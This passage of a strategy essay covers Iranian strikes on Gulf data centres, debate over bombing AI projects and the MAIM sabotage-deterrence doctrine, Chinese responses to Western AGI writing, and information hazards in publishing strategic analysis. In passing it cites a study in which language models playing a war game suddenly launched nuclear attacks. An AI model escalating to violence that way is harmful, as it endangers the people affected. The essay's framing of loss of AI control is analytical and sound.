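Iran later gave broader reasons. On 31 March it threatened 18 American technology and AI companies, accusing them of supplying data that helped to target Iranians for assassination, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, which nobody could independently verify. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) notes that the AWS status page did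 not confirm this, and says Iran had also singled out Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions a reported American or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran.

None of Iran's stated reasons involved superintelligence, and there is no sign that its commanders had read Yudkowsky or Hendrycks. The war has probably done far more than any essay to make data centres look like ordinary targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn that if data centres become hubs for military information, more attacks will follow. A state that later wanted to bomb a rival's AI project could call the project military and cite the attacks in the Gulf as precedent.

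The strikes also complicate MAIM's idea that rivals should leave their data centres exposed. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suggested that sites in the Middle East might need missile defences. A company that bought such defences to stop Iranian drones would also make sabotage harder for everyone else, and a government that expected MAIM to work might see the purchase as preparation to race.

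### A warning or a licence?

Yudkowsky defends naming the airstrike by arguing that wars often start when one government fails to foresee another's response. He mentions a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for softness, and another view that a diplomatic misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait. The Kuwait example supports his argument fairly well, since the American ambassador had told Saddam a week earlier that Washington took no position on his border dispute. The Polish example is weaker because Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler seems to have doubted its will to fight rather than misunderstood its words.

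In 2023 no government had adopted Yudkowsky's warning, so anyone planning a reckless project had little cause to fear it. His better argument, which doesn't depend on deterrence, is that enforcing a treaty may eventually require force and people deserve to know that before deciding whether to support one.

Other campaigners for a ban have left airstrikes out of their proposals. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed an international prohibition on superintelligence enforced by export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He mentioned "potential intervention" without saying what it might involve. His proposal is easier for a politician to endorse, and it doesn't make bombing sound normal. But a government that read it wouldn't know what would happen if it ignored the sanctions, and Yudkowsky wanted to remove that uncertainty.

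Critics of naming the option can object that people may drop its condition as the idea spreads. Yudkowsky would allow a strike only to protect a worldwide ban. Many people who quoted him mentioned the bombing but left out the ban, which is why he complains about invented quotations in part of his 2026 essay. As he says, his opponents had a motive to distort what he wrote. An official who wanted to cripple a foreign competitor would also have a motive to leave out the ban, and could call the competitor's project reckless without accepting any limit at home.

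There is no public record of a government or company giving up an AI project because someone had written about bombing it, or of an official citing such writing to justify an attack. The nuclear taboo survived much franker writing about fighting nuclear wars, which gives some reason to doubt that essays alone could undo a norm against striking data centers. But the data center norm is younger, and Iran has already broken it.

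Violence by individuals is a more immediate concern. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that such violence couldn't work even from the viewpoint of someone who expected extinction. He said that if one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher stopped, another would make the discovery a few months later. He added that leaders who fear extinction from AI were begging their supporters to stay peaceful. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* rejected the idea that only states may use force, and argued that people with no other recourse could be expected to defend themselves against anyone who seemed to be trying to kill them all.

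That comment contains the inference critics worry about, but it comes from a single reader who was arguing against Yudkowsky. It doesn't show what motivated the person who attacked Altman's house. The belief that AI companies may kill everybody is much more widespread than any proposal for airstrikes, and people could reach violent conclusions from it without having heard of the TIME article. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to know what more than one attacker had read and believed.

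There seems to be no published survey on whether people would approve of bombing a foreign data centre to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky says surveys suggest that most people dislike the idea of superintelligence, but someone can want a technology banned without wanting to bomb the country that builds it. The nearest evidence is a CNN poll taken just after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, which found that 56 per cent of Americans disapproved of the strikes, although their government had warned them about an Iranian bomb for two decades.

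## How do Chinese strategists read Western writing on the AGI race?

The three men who proposed MAIM and their best-known critics all write in English for mostly American readers, but the doctrine also needs readers in Beijing. Chinese leaders and scholars have followed American strategists for decades, and their earlier responses give some idea of how American arguments are received in China.

### Xi Jinping answers a Harvard professor

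In 2012 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, began writing about what he called the Thucydides trap. The Greek historian Thucydides had blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison thought that China's rise could have a similar effect on the United States. In a 2015 article, he counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

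Xi was already using the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in November 2013, when he told a group of foreign visitors that countries should work together to avoid it. In a speech in Seattle in September 2015, he said that there was no such trap, but that major countries which kept miscalculating "might create such traps for themselves". In November 2024 he told Biden that the trap was not inevitable and, echoing Reagan's sentence about nuclear war, that a new Cold War should not be fought and could not be won.

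Xi's remark in Seattle is close to Merton's example of two nations that arm because each expects war. Allison would probably have agreed with it, since he had published his cases as a warning. After Xi used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in front of an American audience, each government could be sure that the other knew it.

But the phrase didn't settle what either government should do. If the ruling power's fear causes war, one remedy is for Washington to stop trying to hold China back, which is what Xi asked of Biden. An American who has read the same 16 cases might prefer to stay so far ahead that China never comes close to catching up. Both governments can promise to avoid the trap and carry on as before. Xi may not have read Allison, since speechwriters often choose such references to suit an audience.

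### What missile defence said about American intentions

Specialists in nuclear weapons read American strategy much more closely. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control scholar, apparently Li Bin of Tsinghua University, describes how they read it. He has taken part in the debate himself and doesn't speak for the government.

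American missile defence alarms Chinese experts more than any other development he discusses. If China has 200 warheads that can reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, 10 are left. Forty interceptors would be nearly useless against 200 warheads but would have a fair chance against 10. Beijing can therefore see a system that Washington considers modest and defensive as the second half of a surprise attack. The United States told China that the system was defensive and not aimed at it, but Chinese experts weren't reassured. When the Trump administration announced a much larger system called Golden Dome, Guo Xiaobing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, noted that Washington had for the first time openly named rivals of similar strength as the target.

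Chinese scholars also follow the American argument over whether to accept China's ability to retaliate as a fact of life or build weapons and defences to escape it. According to the Brookings essay, one Chinese interpretation is that the Americans who come to nuclear talks usually hold the first view but can't stop their government from acting on the second. The essay concludes that China has to make its own deterrent more credible.

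Soviet officers also judged American intentions more by the layout of missile silos than by speeches. This way of reading is discouraging for an American author without a government post, because Chinese experts may understand his argument perfectly and still regard it as one side of a domestic quarrel. It also suits anyone in China who wants more warheads. Hines's interviews showed how much of the Soviet build-up had domestic causes.

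Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. American theorists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has much incentive to strike first or build more weapons, and the Brookings author does too. But a second Chinese school, led by Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses it to mean stability between nations in general, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. A Chinese official could sincerely agree to an American proposal for strategic stability in AI while meaning something much broader.

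Past dealings have also made Chinese participants wary. In the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States indicated it would host a return visit at its Nevada test site, then refused. In 2001 the Bush administration asked the organisers of one series of talks to take strategic stability off the agenda.

### What Chinese media kept and what they left out

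*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) is the most systematic study of how the AGI essays were received in China. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four works: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the MAIM paper, *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI.

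Most of the 61 articles reported the essays without taking a position, and many were sympathetic in tone. AI Era, a news account with millions of followers on the messaging service WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports export controls against China and describes the Communist Party as a grave danger. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers. Aschenbrenner's writing drew 13 articles, some of them in a second wave about a year after publication, when his hedge fund's returns made news. The MAIM paper drew six.

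Few of these articles came from state-backed sources. The Paper, a state-owned news outlet, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank that Duff doesn't name discussed MAIM. The rest came mainly from technology and financial media and from users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four works discuss it at length. The financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". Duff thinks editors and contributors probably made these cuts themselves, since anyone in mainland China can apparently open the originals and some articles did discuss the rivalry directly.

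The cuts matter more for some essays than for others. Amodei's warning that humans may lose control of AI is useful to a reader even if the Communist Party has been cut from the text. But MAIM is a claim about what rival states will do to each other, and it makes little sense without the rivals. Duff suggests that MAIM got so little attention because deterrence is a more sensitive subject than AI itself and interests technology enthusiasts less. Hendrycks edits the publication that ran Duff's study, and it had no obvious reason to favour the finding that his own paper had attracted the least notice.

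Duff is hopeful about the influence of such coverage. He cites research by Matt Sheehan showing that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates on AI and bring ideas from them into regulation. This is roughly how Haas thought expert networks gain influence. But the people who write rules for chatbots are seldom those who plan for war, so a warning about losing control of AI could gain influence this way much more easily than a theory of deterrence.

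### Two military scholars on AGI

On 21 January 2025, about six weeks before MAIM appeared, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, ran a full page on AGI and war. Rong and Hu (2025) wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* as members of the National Defense University, which trains China's senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng had been a major general and was the chief designer of the armed forces' first large computer war-gaming system.

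They asked whether AGI could become the "ultimate deterrent", as nuclear weapons had under mutual assured destruction, and doubted it for two reasons. Since nobody has fought a war with AGI, each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and could easily overestimate it. The threat would also depend on who controls the weapons. Requiring human approval for each shot would remove much of AGI's advantage in speed, and with it much of the deterrent effect, while dropping that requirement would let machines decide who lives and dies.

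Rong and Hu also warned that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence would be to strike first, which would make war more likely. Arnold and the RAND critics later made a similar objection to MAIM. Rong and Hu worried about how an adversary that already had AGI could use it on the battlefield, and told readers to prepare for a surprise attack of this kind. They didn't propose sabotaging the adversary's project before it succeeded.

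These Chinese strategists cite foreign work, including the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey on miscalculation as a cause of war, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than oneself, and a study in which language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They don't mention Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay had been out for seven months.

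*PLA Daily* editors review articles for agreement with military and party positions, so officials evidently found the piece acceptable. That doesn't make it doctrine, since it appeared in a forum for discussion and the anonymous translator who published an English version in 2026 found no visible follow-up. Later military writing on AI was mostly about practical matters such as buying and using DeepSeek's models. Still, the article helps fill a gap in Western research. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI, had acknowledged that he couldn't see into the defence sector.

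### Gradual progress and everyday uses

In civilian policy, Beijing talks mostly about using AI. The AI+ plan covers six fields, including science and industry (Cowhig, 2026), and aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan found that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI, and that accounts of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI did not report Xi using the term.

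Even counting Chinese references to AGI is difficult, because the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. An American official who read the term as AGI would think that China had joined a race to AGI when it had actually promised to put AI into factories. Rong and Hu avoided the problem by using the English letters "AGI".

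Some senior Chinese scientists also doubt the American route to AGI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that these scientists thought it unwise to pursue AGI through large generative models alone, and that government planning reflected their doubts. This makes Chinese sabotage of American data centres less likely, because China has less reason to attack a project it expects to disappoint. But the report dates from January 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. China also has fewer advanced chips, which gives its scientists a reason to hope that chips aren't decisive. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

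Mazarr draws on reports of official thinking in China to argue that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applications matter as much as the best models. They also expect free, openly available models to win China users around the world, even if they are less powerful.

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that Xi would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and they may well be right. Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If that figure were 30 per cent and his other two estimates stayed the same, the chance that MAIM describes what will happen would fall from 25 per cent to about 11. But a Chinese expert could accept Delaney's 70 per cent and still expect superintelligence to take decades. He would then agree with MAIM's premise but see no reason to prepare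 for sabotage now.

### The minister and the editorial

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a long article on AI's dangers on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. It appeared in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Apart from Xi, no one else in this section speaks as directly for the state. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen didn't mention the American companies' calls for a slowdown and that nothing suggests he timed his article to answer them.

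Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) summarises the six dangers Chen listed: hostile propaganda that threatens party rule, automated cyberattacks, spying and leaks, foreign control of the technology, disruption to social order, and changes in warfare. Human loss of control over AI, the danger that most worries Amodei and Kokotajlo, isn't among the six headings. Without naming the United States, Chen accused countries that lead in AI of using national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology. He also wrote that China should seize AI's opportunities and step up research on its own chips.

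Chen, China's minister of state security, named two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as evidence that AI was changing cyberattacks, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. He looked to software for evidence of American intentions, much as Chinese nuclear experts looked to interceptors. He may have learned more about the American threat from the release of a model that finds flaws in computer systems than from any essay.

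The clearest official hostility to the essays themselves was a Global Times editorial against Amodei's proposal, also published on 13 September. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the newspaper called his essay a Cold War manual and objected to his request for action against Chinese laboratories that train on the outputs of American models. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, so its editorials are a fair guide to what the party wants the public to think, but they don't commit the government. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder the next day, criticising the increasingly grave tone of American warnings and saying AI should develop in an open and inclusive way that benefits everyone.

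Global Times didn't have to distort Amodei to read him this way. His 2024 essay proposed an "entente" of democracies that would turn its lead in AI into military superiority, and he still wanted chip controls in 2026. Aschenbrenner argues for beating China even more bluntly. Containment is a large part of what these essays recommend, but they also warn about uncontrolled AI, and many of Duff's commentators read them as warnings. Editors who cut the passages about China made it easier for the public to read them that way, while officials with access to the full English text could still read them as plans for containment.

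A third reading, that companies that profit from talk of a race are using it as promotion, comes mainly from Western critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh. This reading would suit Beijing well, and it could support either of the other two, since companies may exaggerate a real danger or a real plan.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought Chen's article drew a red line before the September summit. According to World Journal, he told The New York Times that Beijing saw AI safety as a contest rather than a shared task, and would not trade control over its data or its political security for an international agreement. Twelve days after the article came out, Beijing agreed to the dialogue on AI. Gao could still be right, because the agreement did not require China to give up either of those things. By November, Xi was talking about keeping AI under human control, a subject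 missing from Chen's six headings.

### What silence about MAIM can mean

No Chinese official is known to have responded publicly to MAIM, and Duff's six articles include no official reply. This silence is only weak evidence that Beijing has ignored or rejected the doctrine.

Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that Chinese leaders privately expect sabotage between the two countries at 30 per cent. If they do expect it, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they would say nothing in public. If they don't, they would certainly say nothing. When she hears nothing, her estimate becomes

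(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28.

The silence has hardly changed her opinion, because she expected it whether or not Chinese leaders took MAIM seriously. To discuss it openly, they would have to say whether China was ready to attack American data centres, and saying yes could break the UN Charter's rule against threats. Scholars may avoid the subject because it is sensitive, or write about it in reports that never leave the government.

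China also has experience of deterring enemies through secrecy. After it acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, its arsenal was so small that an enemy might have hoped to destroy it in one strike. Chinese leaders protected it with what the Brookings author calls "quantitative ambiguity", hiding how many weapons they had so that no enemy could be confident of hitting them all. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to keep their AI projects visible and their red lines clear, but China, which has less computing power, may again see an advantage in concealment.

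Whatever the reason for it, the silence is a problem for a doctrine that depends on common knowledge. If sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of success, each government in the hold-back-or-race game has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back in order to hold back itself. If Chinese leaders who don't expect sabotage will race, an analyst who sees only a 28 per cent chance that they expect it can't advise Washington to hold back, even if Beijing has in fact accepted every word of the paper.

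Even a hostile Chinese response would help a little. When Xi denied in Seattle that the Thucydides trap existed, he showed American listeners that he knew the argument. If a Chinese spokesman dismissed MAIM as a pretext for attacking Chinese laboratories, Washington would at least know that Beijing had read the proposal and thought about such an attack.

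## When does publishing strategic analysis do harm?

An author who publishes a doctrine for two governments can't stop others from reading it. Other readers may use it for purposes he never considered, and the governments may draw a conclusion he didn't want. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers of this sort and defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. He listed possible harms but didn't estimate how common they are or whether the benefits of publishing outweigh them.

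### Harm from true statements

Sometimes a general idea is enough to create a risk. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. A competent physicist who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and after August 1945 every government also knew that such a bomb worked. Drawing attention to facts that are already available can create an attention hazard. An enemy has to search among many ways to do harm, and may conclude from a public debate about defending against viral attacks that viruses are more promising than explosives.

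People also copy whole models, a risk Bostrom calls a template hazard. A government that took the Manhattan Project as its template for AI might copy the secrecy along with the ambition, and so alarm its rivals more than necessary. A signaling hazard is the risk created by what a statement reveals about the person making it. If a recently retired general writes about bombing a rival's laboratories, the rival may conclude that serving generals are discussing it too.

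A norm hazard is a risk to norms that last only because people expect each other to keep them. Bostrom's example is corruption, since people benefit from being honest when most others are honest but become victims when most others are corrupt. In strategy, an accurate report that most governments secretly sabotage each other's computer networks could lead the rest to conclude that their restraint is foolish.

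Publication can also spoil a useful pretence. Two governments may each know that the other has sabotaged it and say nothing, because admitting it would oblige them to respond. Bostrom calls the danger of exposing such a pretence a recognition hazard. The harm comes from common knowledge, which self-fulfilling strategy writing is meant to create.

Bostrom's definition leaves out false statements, which can also do harm, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. Experts often disagree about whether a claim in strategic analysis is true, and the best-documented case of an article alarming a nuclear power also involved a dispute about facts.

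### The article that alarmed Moscow

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that mutual assured destruction was ending. They wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. American weapons had become more accurate while Russia's forces had decayed. Russian missile submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000. China had just 18 missiles that could reach other continents.

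They tested the claim by simulating a surprise attack on Russia on a computer, using standard unclassified formulas. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range land-based missile. It still succeeded when they made American weapons 20 per cent less accurate or Russian silos 50 per cent stronger. They cautioned that a real attack would be uncertain and wasn't likely, but argued that Washington was deliberately seeking this ability.

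Embassy Moscow's *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006), a confidential cable that later leaked, describes Russian reactions to a *Foreign Affairs* article on U.S. nuclear primacy. On 28 March a Russian deputy foreign minister raised the article with the American ambassador, and a Kremlin adviser did the same two days later. The defence minister called it "not serious", and the commander of the missile forces told an interviewer that Russia could build missiles to beat any defence. Aleksey Arbatov, a former member of parliament who advised Russia's Security Council, told the embassy that the two professors who wrote the article weren't well known, but that its publication in *Foreign Affairs* made it seem semi-official.

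Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, replied in the *Financial Times* on 29 March. He wrote that the article had "an explosive effect" and that even level-headed Russian analysts took it for the American government's position. He added that anyone who wanted to push Russia and China into cooperating on missiles and nuclear technology could hardly have found a more elegant way. According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, Gaidar also complained that the article could weaken Russia's pro-Western liberals. The strategist Sergey Karaganov suspected that the Americans wanted to provoke Russia into wasting money on weapons.

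Not every Russian reader was hostile. The WPS commentary *A Nuclear Storm in a Teacup* called the media's reaction inappropriate and said the article deserved respect because its authors were worried about American superiority. They were indeed worried, and Press said that he favoured a more restrained foreign policy and that under such a policy the dangers of primacy would probably outweigh its benefits.

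The ambassador told the Russians that the article misrepresented American policy. The Pentagon responded in the September issue of *Foreign Affairs*, in an exchange of letters that also included replies from Russian experts. *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006) opened with the Defense Department's complaint that the article contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity" that it had to respond. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that the United States was cutting its forces and wanted only to be able to retaliate. Keith Payne, who had co-written *Victory is Possible* in 1980, supported him. These denials could not have reassured Moscow much, since a government seeking a first-strike capability would also have denied it.

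Independent experts made a better case against the claim about American intentions. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, pointed out that American war plans had required forces able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of Soviet targets. That requirement was aggressive, but a strike meant to prevent any retaliation would have needed to destroy nearly all the nuclear targets. The physicist Pavel Podvig argued on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), that the article exaggerated Russia's decline and that Russia would have time to disperse its missiles if tensions rose. He later wrote there that the American capability was real and dangerous, though nobody had set out to acquire it.

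Lieber and Press defended themselves in the *Financial Times* two days after Gaidar's article. They said he had not rebutted their key facts and was blaming the messenger. Press said on Podvig's site that they had wanted to start a US debate about whether the weapons upgrades were wise.

The defence that the article was only a messenger is about half right. Russian commanders already knew that their submarines seldom left port. They learned from the article that a respected American journal took the idea of disarming Russia seriously, and many of them overestimated how much this revealed about the US government. But the claim that Washington wanted primacy was an inference made in the article itself, so the defence doesn't cover it.

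Nobody seems to have traced a change in policy to the article. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Puts PR Spin on Its Shrinking Nuclear Arsenal*, a leading Russian missile designer, Yuri Solomonov, announced in April that the state had secured the money for new missiles, and commentators took this as a reply. However, the programmes were already under way, and Safranchuk wrote that autumn that Russia was investing only modestly in nuclear weapons. The American debate that the article was meant to prompt didn't stop the upgrade it questioned most, to a warhead carried by submarines, which the United States finished in 2018. Press had expected China to react more strongly than Russia, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China. But 15 years had passed, and American missile defences gave China a separate reason to build. The documented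 harm is diplomatic, as American officials had to spend time denying a policy that their government had never announced.

### When knowing about a rival makes a race more dangerous

Lieber and Press expected their facts to worry the weaker side. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that accurate information about a race can be dangerous for everyone. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success somewhere in between, depending on how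 hostile the teams are to each other.

Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning at equal safety levels. A team that raises its safety level s by a small amount x adds x/2 to its chance of winning without disaster, since the extra safety matters only if it wins. But its chance of winning also falls by x, which subtracts s times x. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

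If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose and drops its precautions entirely. The stronger team can then keep its precautions only up to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 per cent chance. The average lead over all possible pairs is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Solving the two-team case under three sets of assumptions shows when this holds.

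| What each team knows | Rival's success worth nothing | Rival's success worth half | Worth nothing, and capabilities range from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Its own capability** | 67% | 56% | 15% |
| **Both capabilities** | 67% | 42% | 30% |

Teams that know nothing are always the safest, but a real laboratory already knows a good deal about its own capability. Publishing an accurate account of its rival lets it know both. Under the first set of assumptions, this doesn't change the average danger. It reduces the danger when teams are less hostile, because a team that learns it is well behind can accept losing. It doubles the danger when capabilities vary widely, because a strong team that would have been careful may discover that its rival is just as strong and become less careful.

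*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, drops the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In its model, a lead only makes winning more likely. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. They also found that revealing capabilities can make a race safer if teams discover they are far apart, because they can relax, but more dangerous if they discover they are close, because they cut their precautions further.

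Unlike these teams, governments can negotiate, threaten and change their minds, and they can't reduce a rival's progress to one number. Still, the model gives a reason to worry about the inspections that MAIM's proponents want. If inspectors find the two countries level, each may hurry, unless it fears sabotage enough to hold back. The US-China Commission told Congress that the countries were "neck and neck", the situation this model predicts is most dangerous.

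### What AGI essays could give away

An essay about deterring an AI project has to explain why the project is vulnerable, but explaining this too convincingly could defeat the essay's purpose by prompting the project's owner to fix the weaknesses. Sabotage would then be less likely to succeed, and in the hold-back-or-race game the deterrent disappears once the chance of success falls below 20 per cent.

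Terrorists, criminals and lone attackers can also read published strategic analysis, and threats of retaliation between states may not deter them. They may lack the means to carry out an attack, but an essay that ranks a project's weak points would spare them the search that Bostrom describes. MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher thought MAIM needed security that would stop such people but not a rival government. Detailed writing about vulnerabilities works against this because it helps weaker attackers most, while spy agencies can usually find the weak points themselves.

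An author can do harm by persuading two rival governments that one of them is about to gain a decisive lead. The government that thinks it is ahead may stop negotiating, and the other may take risks or attack early. If the lead is real, the author has created an information hazard. If it isn't, both governments are reacting to a mistake that they may not discover in time.

### The case for publishing

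A deterrent can work only if the other side knows about it, as Perimeter's secrecy shows. This is a reason to publish the existence of a threat and the acts that would trigger it, but not the technical means, because a rival can believe that sabotage is possible without knowing how anyone would do it.

Governments may also have already reached the conclusions that an analyst publishes. Lieber and Press pointed out in their reply to Podvig that he had drafted an analysis of an American strike on Russia similar to theirs. William Stormont, a *Financial Times* reader, wrote that Russia's leaders had learned of their military decline from disasters such as the loss of the submarine *Kursk* and didn't need American academics to tell them. Even so, an official who has buried a worrying report may have to act on it once his minister reads the same conclusions in a newspaper.

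Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Soviet officers privately concluded from America's closely spaced silos that it was planning a first strike, and for two decades no outsider could tell them why they were probably wrong. Lieber and Press, within weeks of publishing, accepted that a gap in Russia's radar coverage might be smaller than they had thought and began recalculating. However, the correction went to readers of a specialist website after the original claim had already reached the Kremlin.

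The public has a stake in nuclear strategy because it pays for the weapons and would be killed by them. Lieber and Press's readers included voters who could ask why the United States needed more accurate warheads. A secret memorandum would have left that question to people whose careers depended on the programme. Attempts to suppress writing can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may decide the idea is valuable.

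### What an author can ask first

Whether publishing an analysis does harm depends partly on whether it is new to the rival. Lieber and Press told Moscow little it didn't already know about Russian submarines, so withholding that information would have protected little. But an idea can be familiar to a rival's specialists and still be new to its leaders. An author should therefore ask which officials already know it, and what they would have to do if it became public that they knew.

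Whether a strategic analysis must be public to be useful depends on how it is meant to work. A proposed red line has to be public, because each government must know that the other has seen it. A study of how well data centres would survive an attack can do most of its good in private, because only a few people can fix the weaknesses. An author can often publish the argument and give the details only to those who need them.

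Authors tend to imagine the readers they want, so it helps to ask how others might use the text. Lieber told a campus newspaper that he and Press had expected controversy (*Professor Stirs Nuclear Discussion*, The Observer, 2006). Press wrote that their article was meant to prompt a debate in America, but it was also useful to Russian advocates of higher military spending. Podvig thought the Russian military and arms industry would gladly use American developments to justify their own programmes. An author could ask how an opponent in each capital would summarise the work in one sentence, then see whether a small change of wording would make that summary harder to write.

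Finally, the harm depends on whether the author can take the analysis back. When a government renounces a doctrine, its rival will at least notice, but an essayist's correction may go unnoticed. Yudkowsky added his notes on nuclear weapons within two days, and people still said that he wanted to drop them on data centres. Corrections are most useful before publication, when a specialist from the rival country can still read a draft. Podvig thought *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* would have been much stronger if it had stressed that the danger didn't depend on American intentions. He said so after Russian ministers had spent months denying that their country was defenceless.
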